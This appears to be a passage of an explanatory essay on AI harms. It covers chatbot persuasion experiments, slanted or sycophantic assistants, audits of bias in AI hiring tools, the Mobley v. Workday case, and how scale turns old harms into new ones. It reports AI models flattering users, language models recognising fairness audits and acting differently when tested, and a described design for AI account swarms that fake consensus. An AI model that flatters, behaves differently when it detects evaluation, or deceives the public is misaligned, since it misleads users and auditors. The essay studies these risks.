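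In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The method does not favour true claims over false ones, so whether it leaves people better informed depends on who writes the chatbot's instructions and how accurate the model is.

### From paid participants to voters

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to start a conversation that most voters would never begin. Getting people to start is harder than keeping them talking. Participants in the *Science* study could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they averaged seven.

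In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. They concluded that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democratic societies, because traditional campaigning was much easier to scale. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

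Suppose a campaign persuades 2 per cent of voters, an invented and rather generous figure, to talk with its chatbot. If each of them shifts by 12.9 points, average opinion across the electorate moves by 0.02 × 12.9, or about a quarter of a point. That could matter in a very close race, but only if the conversations happen shortly before the vote.

The effects of these conversations fade. In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The effect of AI on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. The effect on donations had disappeared. Nobody yet knows whether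 the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether people would stop listening.

Opponents can also answer. Each participant heard one side, whereas voters in a real campaign hear several. If both parties had equally good chatbots with equal reach, much of the effect would presumably cancel out. Opponents can also accuse a chatbot of bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 people who held a misconception about economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read that it was politically biased. But it was defending the consensus among economists, so the warning made people less likely to give up a misconception. Politicians can accuse an honest chatbot of bias as easily as a slanted one.

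Labelling messages as AI-generated is a weaker defence against persuasion than accusing the chatbot of bias. A 2026 study found that such labels did not make messages less persuasive, and the voters in the *Nature* experiments knew that a chatbot was trying to persuade them.

### Assistants with a slant

A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose assistants every week, so an assistant that argued for one side could reach its users without advertising.

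A one-sided chatbot can also shift people's opinions while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. Its suggestions moved both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey towards that answer. Unlike the voters who talked with a campaigning chatbot, these participants had asked for help with a text, not for an argument.

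*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study that used a similar assistant and the same topic, offers an explanation. People who write alone search their memory for ideas, but those who write with an assistant mostly judge and build on the ideas it presents, so they may never think of the arguments it leaves out.

In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI, and more than 11,000 others judged the results. AI assistance distorted the readers' impression of the writers. If this happens on a large scale, people could misjudge what their fellow citizens think.

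Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, is a different kind of one-sidedness. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to like answers that agree with them. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. After talking with a flattering model about a quarrel, participants were more certain they were right and less willing to make up. Flattery leaves each person more convinced of what they already thought, rather than moving a population in one direction. Echo chambers, which are on Hinton's list of harms, have much the same effect, and so can human flatterers.

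Assistants can also have a political lean that nobody chose, and can move voters without anyone intending it. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) found that 18 language models preferred the Democratic candidate for president to the Republican one. They then had 935 registered American voters discuss the candidates with three of the models, which had no instructions to persuade. The Democratic lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Companies have since worked on political balance, so the size and even the direction of the lean may have changed.

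### One company's settings, millions of conversations

Human canvassers have slants too, but their slants differ. Suppose each of N canvassers leans by about s points, to the left or the right at random. The leans mostly cancel, and the average lean over all their conversations is typically about

s / √N

If 10,000 canvassers each lean by 2 points, independently and with either direction equally likely, their average lean is typically about 0.02 points. If a single model with a 2-point lean holds all the conversations, the average lean stays at 2 points however many people it talks to. This is a form of algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations or people rely on the same system and so share its mistakes.

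Canvassers for one party also lean the same way, but the party has to recruit and instruct them. Some will improvise or refuse, and one may tell a journalist what the instructions were. A company can change what its chatbot tells every user by editing one set of instructions or releasing a new version of the model.

Such changes have already happened, apparently without any political plan. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which were thought to be the same size and to differ only in their later training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. There is no sign that OpenAI intended either change. In April 2025, the company withdrew another update of the same model within days because it flattered users too much.

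In a more overtly political case in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the topic was so out of place, but they would have been much less likely to notice if Grok had merely favoured one side when asked about immigration.

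A chatbot company can slant what millions of people read or hear, as newspaper owners and broadcasters have long been able to do, and its chatbot can also answer each person's objections, as a canvasser does. No human organisation has had both abilities on this scale. Rivals can point to a slanted newspaper article because everyone can read the same newspaper, but chatbot conversations are private and all differ, so a user who gets a one-sided answer cannot see what others were told.

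Even if two parties had equal access to the best model, its supplier could still decide which positions it will argue for, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out. Competition limits this power somewhat, since people can switch to another assistant if they distrust the first. Outsiders can also ask a model a thousand questions and count which way its answers lean, which would be impossible with a thousand canvassers, although the company can change the model the next day.

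Smaller groups can also make persuasive chatbots. The tuning described in the *Science* paper made an open model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone running such a model would avoid any restrictions that the large companies impose, but would still have to find people willing to talk to it.

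## Does automated hiring discriminate more than human recruiters do?

Bias and discrimination came first on Hinton's Toronto list, and economists have measured the human baseline for this harm better than for disinformation or persuasion. In most tests, language models released since 2024 have treated applicants with Black or female names at least as well as identical applicants with white or male names. Large American employers treat applicants with Black names less favorably than those with white names. But the tests of language models cover only part of what a hiring system does, and they provide little evidence about how it treats older or disabled applicants.

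### How much do employers discriminate without AI?

Economists measure hiring discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications. They randomly assign each application a name that suggests a race or sex, then count the replies. Since nothing else differs systematically, a gap in replies must come from how employers react to the name.

In the early 2000s Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés in response to newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names like Emily and Greg received 50 per cent more callbacks than equivalent résumés with names like Lakisha and Jamal, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). Callbacks were rare, so the gap was only about three percentage points.

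Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, sending more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They picked up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent each job four pairs of applications. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25 per cent to 23 per cent.

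Companies varied widely around that average. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that almost certainly discriminated. Men and women did equally well on average because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Applicants whose graduation dates implied they were over 40 had a contact rate 0.6 percentage points lower.

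Racial gaps were much smaller at companies whose callbacks came from the same few phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruiting. A company may therefore be able to reduce discrimination by centralising its hiring, without AI.

The applications went through company websites, and software may have screened some of them, so the baseline may not be purely human. But the gaps hardly varied between the suppliers of those websites, so Kline and colleagues thought screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between companies. The experiment ended at the first contact, so it does not show who would have got the job.

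### How a hiring system acquires bias

A company can train a program to look for applicants who resemble the people it hired before. If its managers used to prefer men, the program will learn to reward whatever was more common on men's résumés, even if nobody tells it which applicants are men.

Amazon began building a résumé-screening tool in 2014 and trained it on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers made it ignore those terms but could not rule out its penalizing others, and the company abandoned the project.

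The terms it might have found are proxies, details that stand in for a protected trait. Proxies remain in a résumé after the name is removed. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* describes evidence that employers infer gender from anonymous résumés, and argues that the applicant's language is the most informative clue. The college an applicant attended can reveal race, and a long gap between jobs may point to an illness or a child.

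Large language models pick up bias from stereotypes in their training text, not from one company's hiring records. Developers then train them further to behave acceptably, which can weaken a bias or reverse it.

The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how AI models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models. They gave female candidates lower scores when an advertisement used agentic language, which stresses traits such as ambition and independence. Communal language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed this penalty. The penalty was 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (an effect in every comparison). Coded hints that outsiders were unwelcome had a much larger effect on non-white candidates, between 0.65 and 0.76. However, the experiment explicitly labelled each candidate's group, which real résumés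 rarely do, and the label was the main cause of the bias.

### Audits of AI models since 2024

The best-known evidence against AI screening is *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024). Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models rather than chatbots. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search tool can use these models to rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. Adding a name changes a résumé's numbers slightly, which can move it up or down in the ranking.

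White-associated names did significantly better in 85 per cent of the tests, and female-associated names in only 11 per cent. In some comparisons, Wilson and Caliskan found Black men at a disadvantage every time. These are percentages of statistical tests, not of applicants, so they show that the bias was consistent but not how many people would lose an interview.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, came closer to the experiments on employers. They gave 14 language models about 6,000 real job postings and asked whether to call each applicant for a phone interview, yes or no. Each posting had four pairs of applicants who were identical except for a Black or white name, making 24,024 pairs. Only pairs with different answers affect the result. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named applicant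 did, and n the total, then the gap in percentage points is

gap = 100 × (b − c) / n

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and the applicant with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. In the other 94 per cent of pairs, both applicants got the same answer. The table compares some of the models with the employers in the 2022 experiment. Positive numbers show an advantage for white or male applicants, and negative numbers show one for Black or female applicants.

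| | White–Black gap, in points | Male–female gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Large US employers | +2.1 | about 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | about 0 | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.4 | about 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | about 0 | about 0 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, most strongly the small Llama-3.1-8B, by 3.0 points, though two of those nine results could be due to chance, given the number of tests. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and then improved. OpenAI's models fit that pattern, moving from +2.1 points in 2023 to −0.6 in 2024 and about zero in 2026. But the researchers included only one model from 2023 and did not test what caused the change.

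Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found even less in a September 2026 audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For hiring, lending and medical triage, they invented 12 applicants each and gave every applicant 40 different names. After allowing for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference by race or gender in any field. In hiring, Black and white applicants' chances of being shortlisted differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than half a point, so a gap like the one among large employers would have been easy to see. But the models shortlisted more than half of the applicants, while the employers had contacted fewer than a quarter, and a model might behave differently when it has to be more selective.

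Language models can also favour their own writing, a bias that researchers had no reason to test for in the older experiments. Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang reported in 2025 that models preferred résumés they had written to equally good ones by people. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist. Human recruiters may also like people who write as they do, but a model may have written thousands of the applications it screens, which no recruiter has done.

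### Why the results differ

Audits sometimes disagree for reasons other than a model's release date. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias in its screening of résumés. The other found no racial or gender bias, but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

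One reason is the comparison that researchers choose. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names against the same résumés without them. One Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower when it had a name, whether the name was male or female and whether it suggested a Black, Hispanic or white applicant. A study that compared only Black names with white ones might have missed this, because both lowered the score. One Claude model scored a well-qualified résumé higher when it had a name, whether male or female.

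A model's bias might also depend on how the question is posed. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking several side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage, and did not find it.

When the researchers showed a model four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for, it described a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. The models ranked all such applications equal, but they also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence about race. When the applications differed in quality, which hid the purpose of the test, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2 per cent of the time. The rankings from this disguised version are therefore more informative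 than those from the usual audit.

Small mistakes in a study's design can look like discrimination. In one part of the study, Black names had by chance been assigned to weaker applications, so rewording the instructions appeared to lower Black applicants' scores by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the difference fell to about 0.01. Being listed first also raised an applicant's rank by about a tenth of a position, which was as large as any demographic effect.

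Many audits are also too small. An audit needs about 10,000 applications per group to detect a gap of two percentage points when half of the applicants succeed, by the same rule of thumb that gives 440,000 voters for a study of a weak advertisement. Pairing identical applications greatly reduces the number of applications needed, but an audit of a few hundred résumés could still easily miss such a gap or get its direction wrong.

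### Recruiters who take advice from AI

Employers often point out that software only recommends applicants and a person decides. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) tested how well this protects against biased recommendations. In the experiment, 528 people chose between applicants for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one race. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they chose applicants of every race at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, they chose its applicants up to 90 per cent of the time. Even people who thought poorly of the recommendations were sometimes influenced by them.

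The participants were not making real hires and may have guessed that the study was about race. People, like language models, may behave better when they recognise a test, which could explain why the participants showed no bias without AI, unlike the employers who did not know they were in an experiment. The result still suggests that people are a poor safeguard against biased recommendations, at least when they have no strong view of the applicants.

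AI can also change the evidence recruiters use. In a field experiment published in 2025, the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that filled customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent more still employed after a month. The AI interviews seem to have drawn out more relevant information. Of the applicants given a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI.

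This is some of the best evidence that AI can improve hiring, because it comes from real jobs and follows people after they started work. It did not test for racial bias, although applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination about half as often as those interviewed by human recruiters. It covers one firm and one kind of work, where good interviews may be fairly easy to standardise.

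### Less biased than what it replaces

Hinton has argued that bias is easier to fix than most problems AI causes, provided the goal is a system less biased than the one it replaces, not a perfectly unbiased one. One reason he gives is that engineers can freeze a model and measure its bias, whereas people change their behaviour when someone examines it.

On race, the evidence mostly supports him. Twelve of the 13 later models that Gao and colleagues tested had a smaller gap than the average large employer, whichever group the gap favored. This is fair progress over three years, since GPT-3.5-turbo was about as biased as the employers.

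The comparison is less favourable to the models on gender. Large employers treated men and women equally on average, but ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women. A company that treated men and women equally would have introduced a gap of almost six points by letting Claude 3 Haiku choose its interviewees. A company that had favoured men might have become fairer on average by using a model that favoured them less. So whether a system meets Hinton's target depends on how biased the employer's own recruiters are, which few employers know.

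Hinton's point about measurement is only partly right. Sending a model 40,000 requests costs much less than sending employers 83,000 applications. But models now detect the usual audits, so the difference between examining a machine and examining a person is smaller than he assumed. An auditor can disguise the test, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, but only by making it more complicated.

An audit that only swaps names also misses discrimination by proxy. Suppose a system rejects everyone who has been out of work for more than a year, and this applies to 10 per cent of the men who apply and 30 per cent of the women. Then 90 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the women pass, so the women's rate is 78 per cent of the men's. American regulators have traditionally treated a figure below 80 per cent as a warning sign. But the audit would find nothing wrong, because the man and woman it compares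 have the same work history and the system treats them alike.

The example shows that the reassuring results about names cannot settle whether automated hiring is fair. It doesn't show that AI is worse, since a human recruiter using the same rule would do the same damage. Finding this kind of bias requires data on real applicants' outcomes, which vendors and employers hold. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, while the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, including these, to December 2027.

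### Algorithmic monoculture

Automation can increase the total amount of propaganda, but automated screening does not increase the number of people who fail to get a job. If 100 people apply for ten vacancies, 90 will be turned down however the employer chooses. Automation can change which applicants are rejected, and whether the same people are rejected by every employer.

Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects her with probability 0.3. If they judge her independently, the chance that all ten reject her is

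0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about six in a million. If all ten use the same system and it gives them all the same answer, the chance is 0.3. In both cases the average error rate is 30 per cent and she can expect three rejections, but with a shared system those rejections come all at once or not at all. An audit of any single employer would find the same error rate either way. This is algorithmic monoculture, and here it makes her total exclusion about 50,000 times as likely.

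If five of the ten employers share a system and the other five judge independently, she in effect faces six independent decisions. The chance that all ten reject her is then 0.3⁶, or about seven in 10,000. Even a few independent employers remove most of the risk that she is rejected everywhere.

Human recruiters are not fully independent, though, because they share stereotypes. Kline and colleagues could not rule out that all 108 companies favoured white names at least slightly, but the companies differed a lot in how much they did so. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that workers may be able to avoid prejudice by going to employers who do not share it. This is easier if a minority of companies do most of the discriminating. If companies share one automated system, anyone it misjudges loses this option, even if the system is less biased on average than human recruiters.

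Monoculture can hurt employers as well. In a mathematical model from 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that an algorithm can be more accurate than each employer's own judgement and still leave employers as a group with worse hires. When all employers use the same ranking, they lose the independent judgements that could correct its mistakes.

It is hard to tell how close real hiring is to the extreme case. Many employers may use the same vendor but set up its software differently, and a system can reject someone for one job and recommend the same person for another. One advantage of a shared system is that correcting a fault helps applicants everywhere at once.

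### Mobley v. Workday

The most important legal test of these questions is a California lawsuit against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and being rejected each time. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reports that some rejections came within hours. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race.

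The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces old biases, the same problem that ruined Amazon's tool. Workday denies this and says its customers control whom they reject. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the case continue on the ground of disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group more than others.

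In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective age claim. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. Labor and Employment Law Insights reported that Workday had told the court its platform handled about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period at issue. That figure covers the whole platform and does not show how many of those applications AI had screened.

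A ruling in June 2026 went mostly against Workday. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* said the court let claims under California law proceed, even for people who lived and applied elsewhere, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday ran the screening from California. The court also accepted that a vendor that performs hiring tasks for employers can be directly liable for its own discrimination. One plaintiff may argue that the software inferred a disability from signs such as gaps in employment. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

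On 14 September the plaintiffs asked to sue as nationwide classes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argued that no evidence showed its AI had scored the great majority of the people who joined. The three features in dispute came from two companies that had trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. In the applications the plaintiffs described, 112 employers had switched them on and nearly 500 had not. If that is right, these employers were much less of a monoculture than Workday's market share suggests.

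Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most people would get those outcomes from most employers with or without AI. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say the platform received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. For the same reason, Mobley's 100 rejections prove little on their own. If each application had an independent one-in-13 chance of an offer, only about three in 10,000 people who applied 100 times would get no offers, but many people apply that often, so some would still get none.

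It would help to compare rejection rates by age and race at employers that used the features with those at similar employers that did not. The plaintiffs' expert could not do this for age because the data Workday handed over did not include applicants' ages. Lin will hear both of Workday's challenges on 9 March 2027, and will then have to decide whether the applicants can sue as groups. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminated against any of them.

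## When does doing an old harm faster and at larger scale change its nature?

The acceleration argument is that AI multiplies existing harms, and this is often true. If fraudsters make ten times as many successful attempts, they do ten times the damage, and the police need to do ten times as much of what they did before. But some harms get worse suddenly instead of steadily, because something that used to contain them stops working. Such a harm may need a different response, even if it is not new.

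### Schneier's four dimensions

In *How AI Will Change Democracy*, Bruce Schneier accepts that AI will mostly do things people already do, but expects the tasks themselves to change. He looks for changes in speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Trading programs matter because they are faster than human traders, and chess programs because they use more sophisticated strategies. AI-run social media accounts worry him because of their scale. His example of scope is law enforcement. Nearly every driver breaks traffic rules, and most get away with it because the police cannot watch every road. If software caught every violation, people would drive very differently.

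Schneier thinks some changes of degree become changes of kind. He considers high-speed trading fundamentally different from ordinary trading, and thinks millions of AI-run accounts could change the nature of propaganda. He was more cautious in an earlier essay, *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy* (2023), where he wrote that nobody knew how effective AI propaganda would be.

The claim that a harm has become "fundamentally different" is hard to test, because anyone can call a large change fundamental or not after it has happened. A testable claim would specify in advance what AI will increase, what measurable thing should respond, and roughly where the response should stop being gradual. Schneier comes close to this for lawsuits, but not for propaganda. Suing is expensive, so a lawsuit shows that the person suing is serious. If suing became free, he expects that it would no longer show this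 and that the number of cases would overwhelm the courts. A researcher could count the cases, measure how long they take, and check whether people who receive a legal threat still settle as often. If cases rose tenfold and the other two figures hardly changed, Schneier would be wrong.

### An older dispute about computers

Philosophers had a similar argument about computers long before chatbots. In 1985, James Moor argued in *What Is Computer Ethics?* that computers were revolutionary because people could program them for almost any task, not because they were cheap and common, since pencils are too. This flexibility gives people new choices for which they have no rules, or only rules that fit badly, a situation he called a policy vacuum.

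Moor also suggested that one sign an activity has been transformed is that people start to ask a different question about it. During the 1984 US presidential election, television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. People had been asking how efficiently computers count votes, but now they had to ask whether an election is fair if some voters know the projected winner before they vote.

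In *The Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, Walter Maner (1996) argued that computers create moral problems that would not otherwise exist. His evidence was that some cases have no satisfactory analogy with any other machine. A later version of the paper, *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, gives the example of a programmer who takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts. The programmer makes $6,000 a year, and no victim loses a noticeable amount. The theft works only because moving half a cent by computer costs far less than half a cent. Maner had once thought that problems computers merely aggravate also deserved special status, but he had given up that view.

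Moor had described nearly the same crime eleven years earlier and called it "an ordinary case of stealing". He and Maner agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether committing a wrong by an unusual method makes the wrong itself unusual.

Deborah Johnson, in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, denied that computers require a new ethical theory, but thought it too simple to apply the old rules mechanically. She described computer problems as new species of traditional moral issues, such as privacy and property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, she had been debating the question with Maner since the 1970s, when they were colleagues. Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, found none of Maner's cases indisputably unique. Maner's supporters could reply that unique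 cases might yet turn up, but Floridi and Sanders pointed out that no evidence could refute that claim.

Herman Tavani reviewed the dispute the same year and later returned to it in a textbook. McKinlay's *Introduction to Cyberethics* (2017), a lecturer's summary of the textbook, includes Tavani's most useful point, that it is a fallacy to conclude that a technology raises unique moral issues just because it has unique features. For example, a chatbot that argues with a million people at once is new, but people misled voters long before such chatbots existed.

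On the moral question, Johnson seems to be right about most of the harms discussed so far, since nobody needs a new ethical theory to condemn them. But an old wrong may still need new rules if the existing ones relied on something the technology has removed. In Johnson's example, a shop could always have recorded everything each customer bought, but this would have been difficult and expensive. Customers hardly needed a law against it until computers made it effortless.

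### When a capacity runs out

Suppose a team of fact-checkers can handle 100 claims a day. In the standard queue model, claims arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the team deals with them in order. The average delay in days, from a claim's arrival to the end of the check, is

delay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

When claims rise by 10 per cent, from 90 to 99 a day, the average delay grows tenfold, from 0.1 day to a whole day. The team needs spare capacity to catch up after a busy spell, and at 99 claims it has almost none. At 100 claims a day or more, the delay grows without limit. At 110, the backlog grows by about 10 claims a day, so after a month a new claim waits behind about 300 others.

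Anyone can test for this change of kind, because the model specifies the quantity, the response and the threshold. But the change matters most where someone has to deal with every case. Fact-checkers can ignore nearly all false stories, since most get few readers, and check the few that spread. A court cannot ignore most of its cases, so Schneier's prediction about lawsuits is more plausible than the idea that volume alone will defeat fact-checkers.

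AI can also raise capacity. If software helped the team check 1,000 claims a day, the team could easily handle 110. Schneier mentions, without enthusiasm, that courts could use AI to deal with AI-written lawsuits.

### When cost no longer limits attempts

Many institutions depend on certain tasks taking effort, though nobody planned it. Schneier describes how legislators' offices sort constituents' letters into two piles, for and against, and compare their heights. This is a crude but sensible way to measure opinion if each letter takes someone half an hour to write. If software lets one person produce a thousand different letters in that time, the taller pile may only reflect which side used it.

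Cost also determines which attempts are worth making. A fraudulent message pays on average if

chance of success × gain > cost of the message

Suppose one fraudulent message in 10,000 brings in $1,000, an average of 10 cents each. At the midpoint of Musser's figures, a short post costs 36 cents to write by hand, or 12 cents if a free model drafts it, a person checks it and half the drafts are usable. The fraud loses money either way. If nobody checks the drafts, a message costs a tiny fraction of a cent and the fraud becomes profitable. Saving the first 24 cents didn't change the number of victims, but saving the next 12 made it worth committing a fraud that nobody would have bothered with before. Maner's half-cent theft depends on the same arithmetic.

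This mechanism can also do good. People who can't afford a lawyer might be able to contest an eviction or a refused benefit, and some of the additional cases overwhelming the courts Schneier describes would be justified.

### When errors coincide

Algorithmic monoculture can shut one applicant out of every job at once. Errors that happen together can also overwhelm the people who fix them. Suppose 1,000 benefits offices each have a 1 per cent chance, on any day, of a fault that stops payments. If the faults are independent, about ten offices fail on a typical day and almost never more than 30, so a repair team that can fix 30 offices a day will cope. If all the offices share one system, they all fail together on about one day in 100. The average is still ten failures a day, but the team now needs more than a month to fix every office, leaving some people unpaid for weeks.

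Maner gives an example from the stock market. On 11 September 1986 the Dow Jones index fell by 86.61 points, or more than 4 per cent. Many analysts believed that trading programs had accelerated the fall, though not started it. The programs tracked the same prices, so the same profitable trade appeared on many computers at once. Ordinary investors then saw prices falling and sold too. A person could have done the calculations on paper, but the opportunity would have gone before they finished.

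Human traders also panic together, and markets crashed before computers existed. Trading programs made the selling faster, which left people less time to notice that there was no good reason for it.

### When nobody has to help

A large deception used to need many people, any of whom might refuse or talk. If N people know about an operation, and each independently has a chance q of exposing it within a year, the chance that it stays secret for the year is

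(1 − q)^N

Suppose q, the chance that any one person talks, is 1 per cent. An operation with 400 people, about the size of the Internet Research Agency in 2016, then has about a 2 per cent chance of staying secret, while one with five people has a 95 per cent chance. Loyal or frightened employees may be much less likely to talk, but hiring still risks exposure, as when Cyber Front Z offered a job to a reporter.

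Operators found ways around this before AI. The people who worked for Russia's sham think tank in Latin America apparently did not know who was paying them, so they had little to reveal. A commercial chatbot does not remove the risk entirely either. Its maker can train it to refuse and can see what customers ask for, which is how OpenAI caught the think tank's operators. When an operator runs an open model on their own computer, no company can see the requests, and users can often remove the model's refusals.

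This may be the least appreciated of the four mechanisms. People's reluctance to take part has limited many harms besides propaganda, but no one recorded it as a cost.

### How an AI swarm would work

An AI swarm could use most of these mechanisms together. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that can keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions in real time, operate with little human supervision, and work across several platforms.

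An operator might, for example, want to weaken trust in an election commission. The software would map who talks to whom online and pick out receptive communities. It would invent people, each with a face, a history and the local slang, and have them join ordinary conversations for months. It would test many versions of a message and pass the ones that drew the best response to the other accounts. The accounts would post at different times and in different styles, because platforms look for fake networks by searching for accounts that behave too much alike.

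Earlier networks of fake accounts could do little of this. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues compared them to megaphones that repeat one script. In 2016, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to the Internet Research Agency's posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the limits of human labour. That explanation is incomplete, because more posts in better English might have reached only the same 1 per cent.

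### Why a false consensus could be worse than a lie

The *Science* paper's reasoning suggests that false consensus is a more serious harm than individual lies, though it does not explicitly rank them. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, three of the researchers, come closer to saying so in their essay *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*. They argue that no democracy can guarantee that people hear the truth, but public debate depends on people speaking independently, and a bot swarm destroys that independence.

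People reasonably treat other people's opinions as evidence. Suppose a voter has no idea whether a claim is true and assumes that any stranger is right 60 per cent of the time. If one stranger asserts the claim, the odds that it is true rise from 1 to 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and the voter should be 60 per cent sure. If ten strangers reach the same view independently, the odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the voter should be 98 per cent sure. But if the ten strangers are accounts run by one operator, they count as at most one opinion, and the voter should be no more than 60 per cent sure.

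Few people calculate like this, but Schroeder and colleagues expect most people to follow what their peers seem to think more than the evidence. People who wrongly believe they are outnumbered may also keep quiet, which makes the false majority look more convincing.

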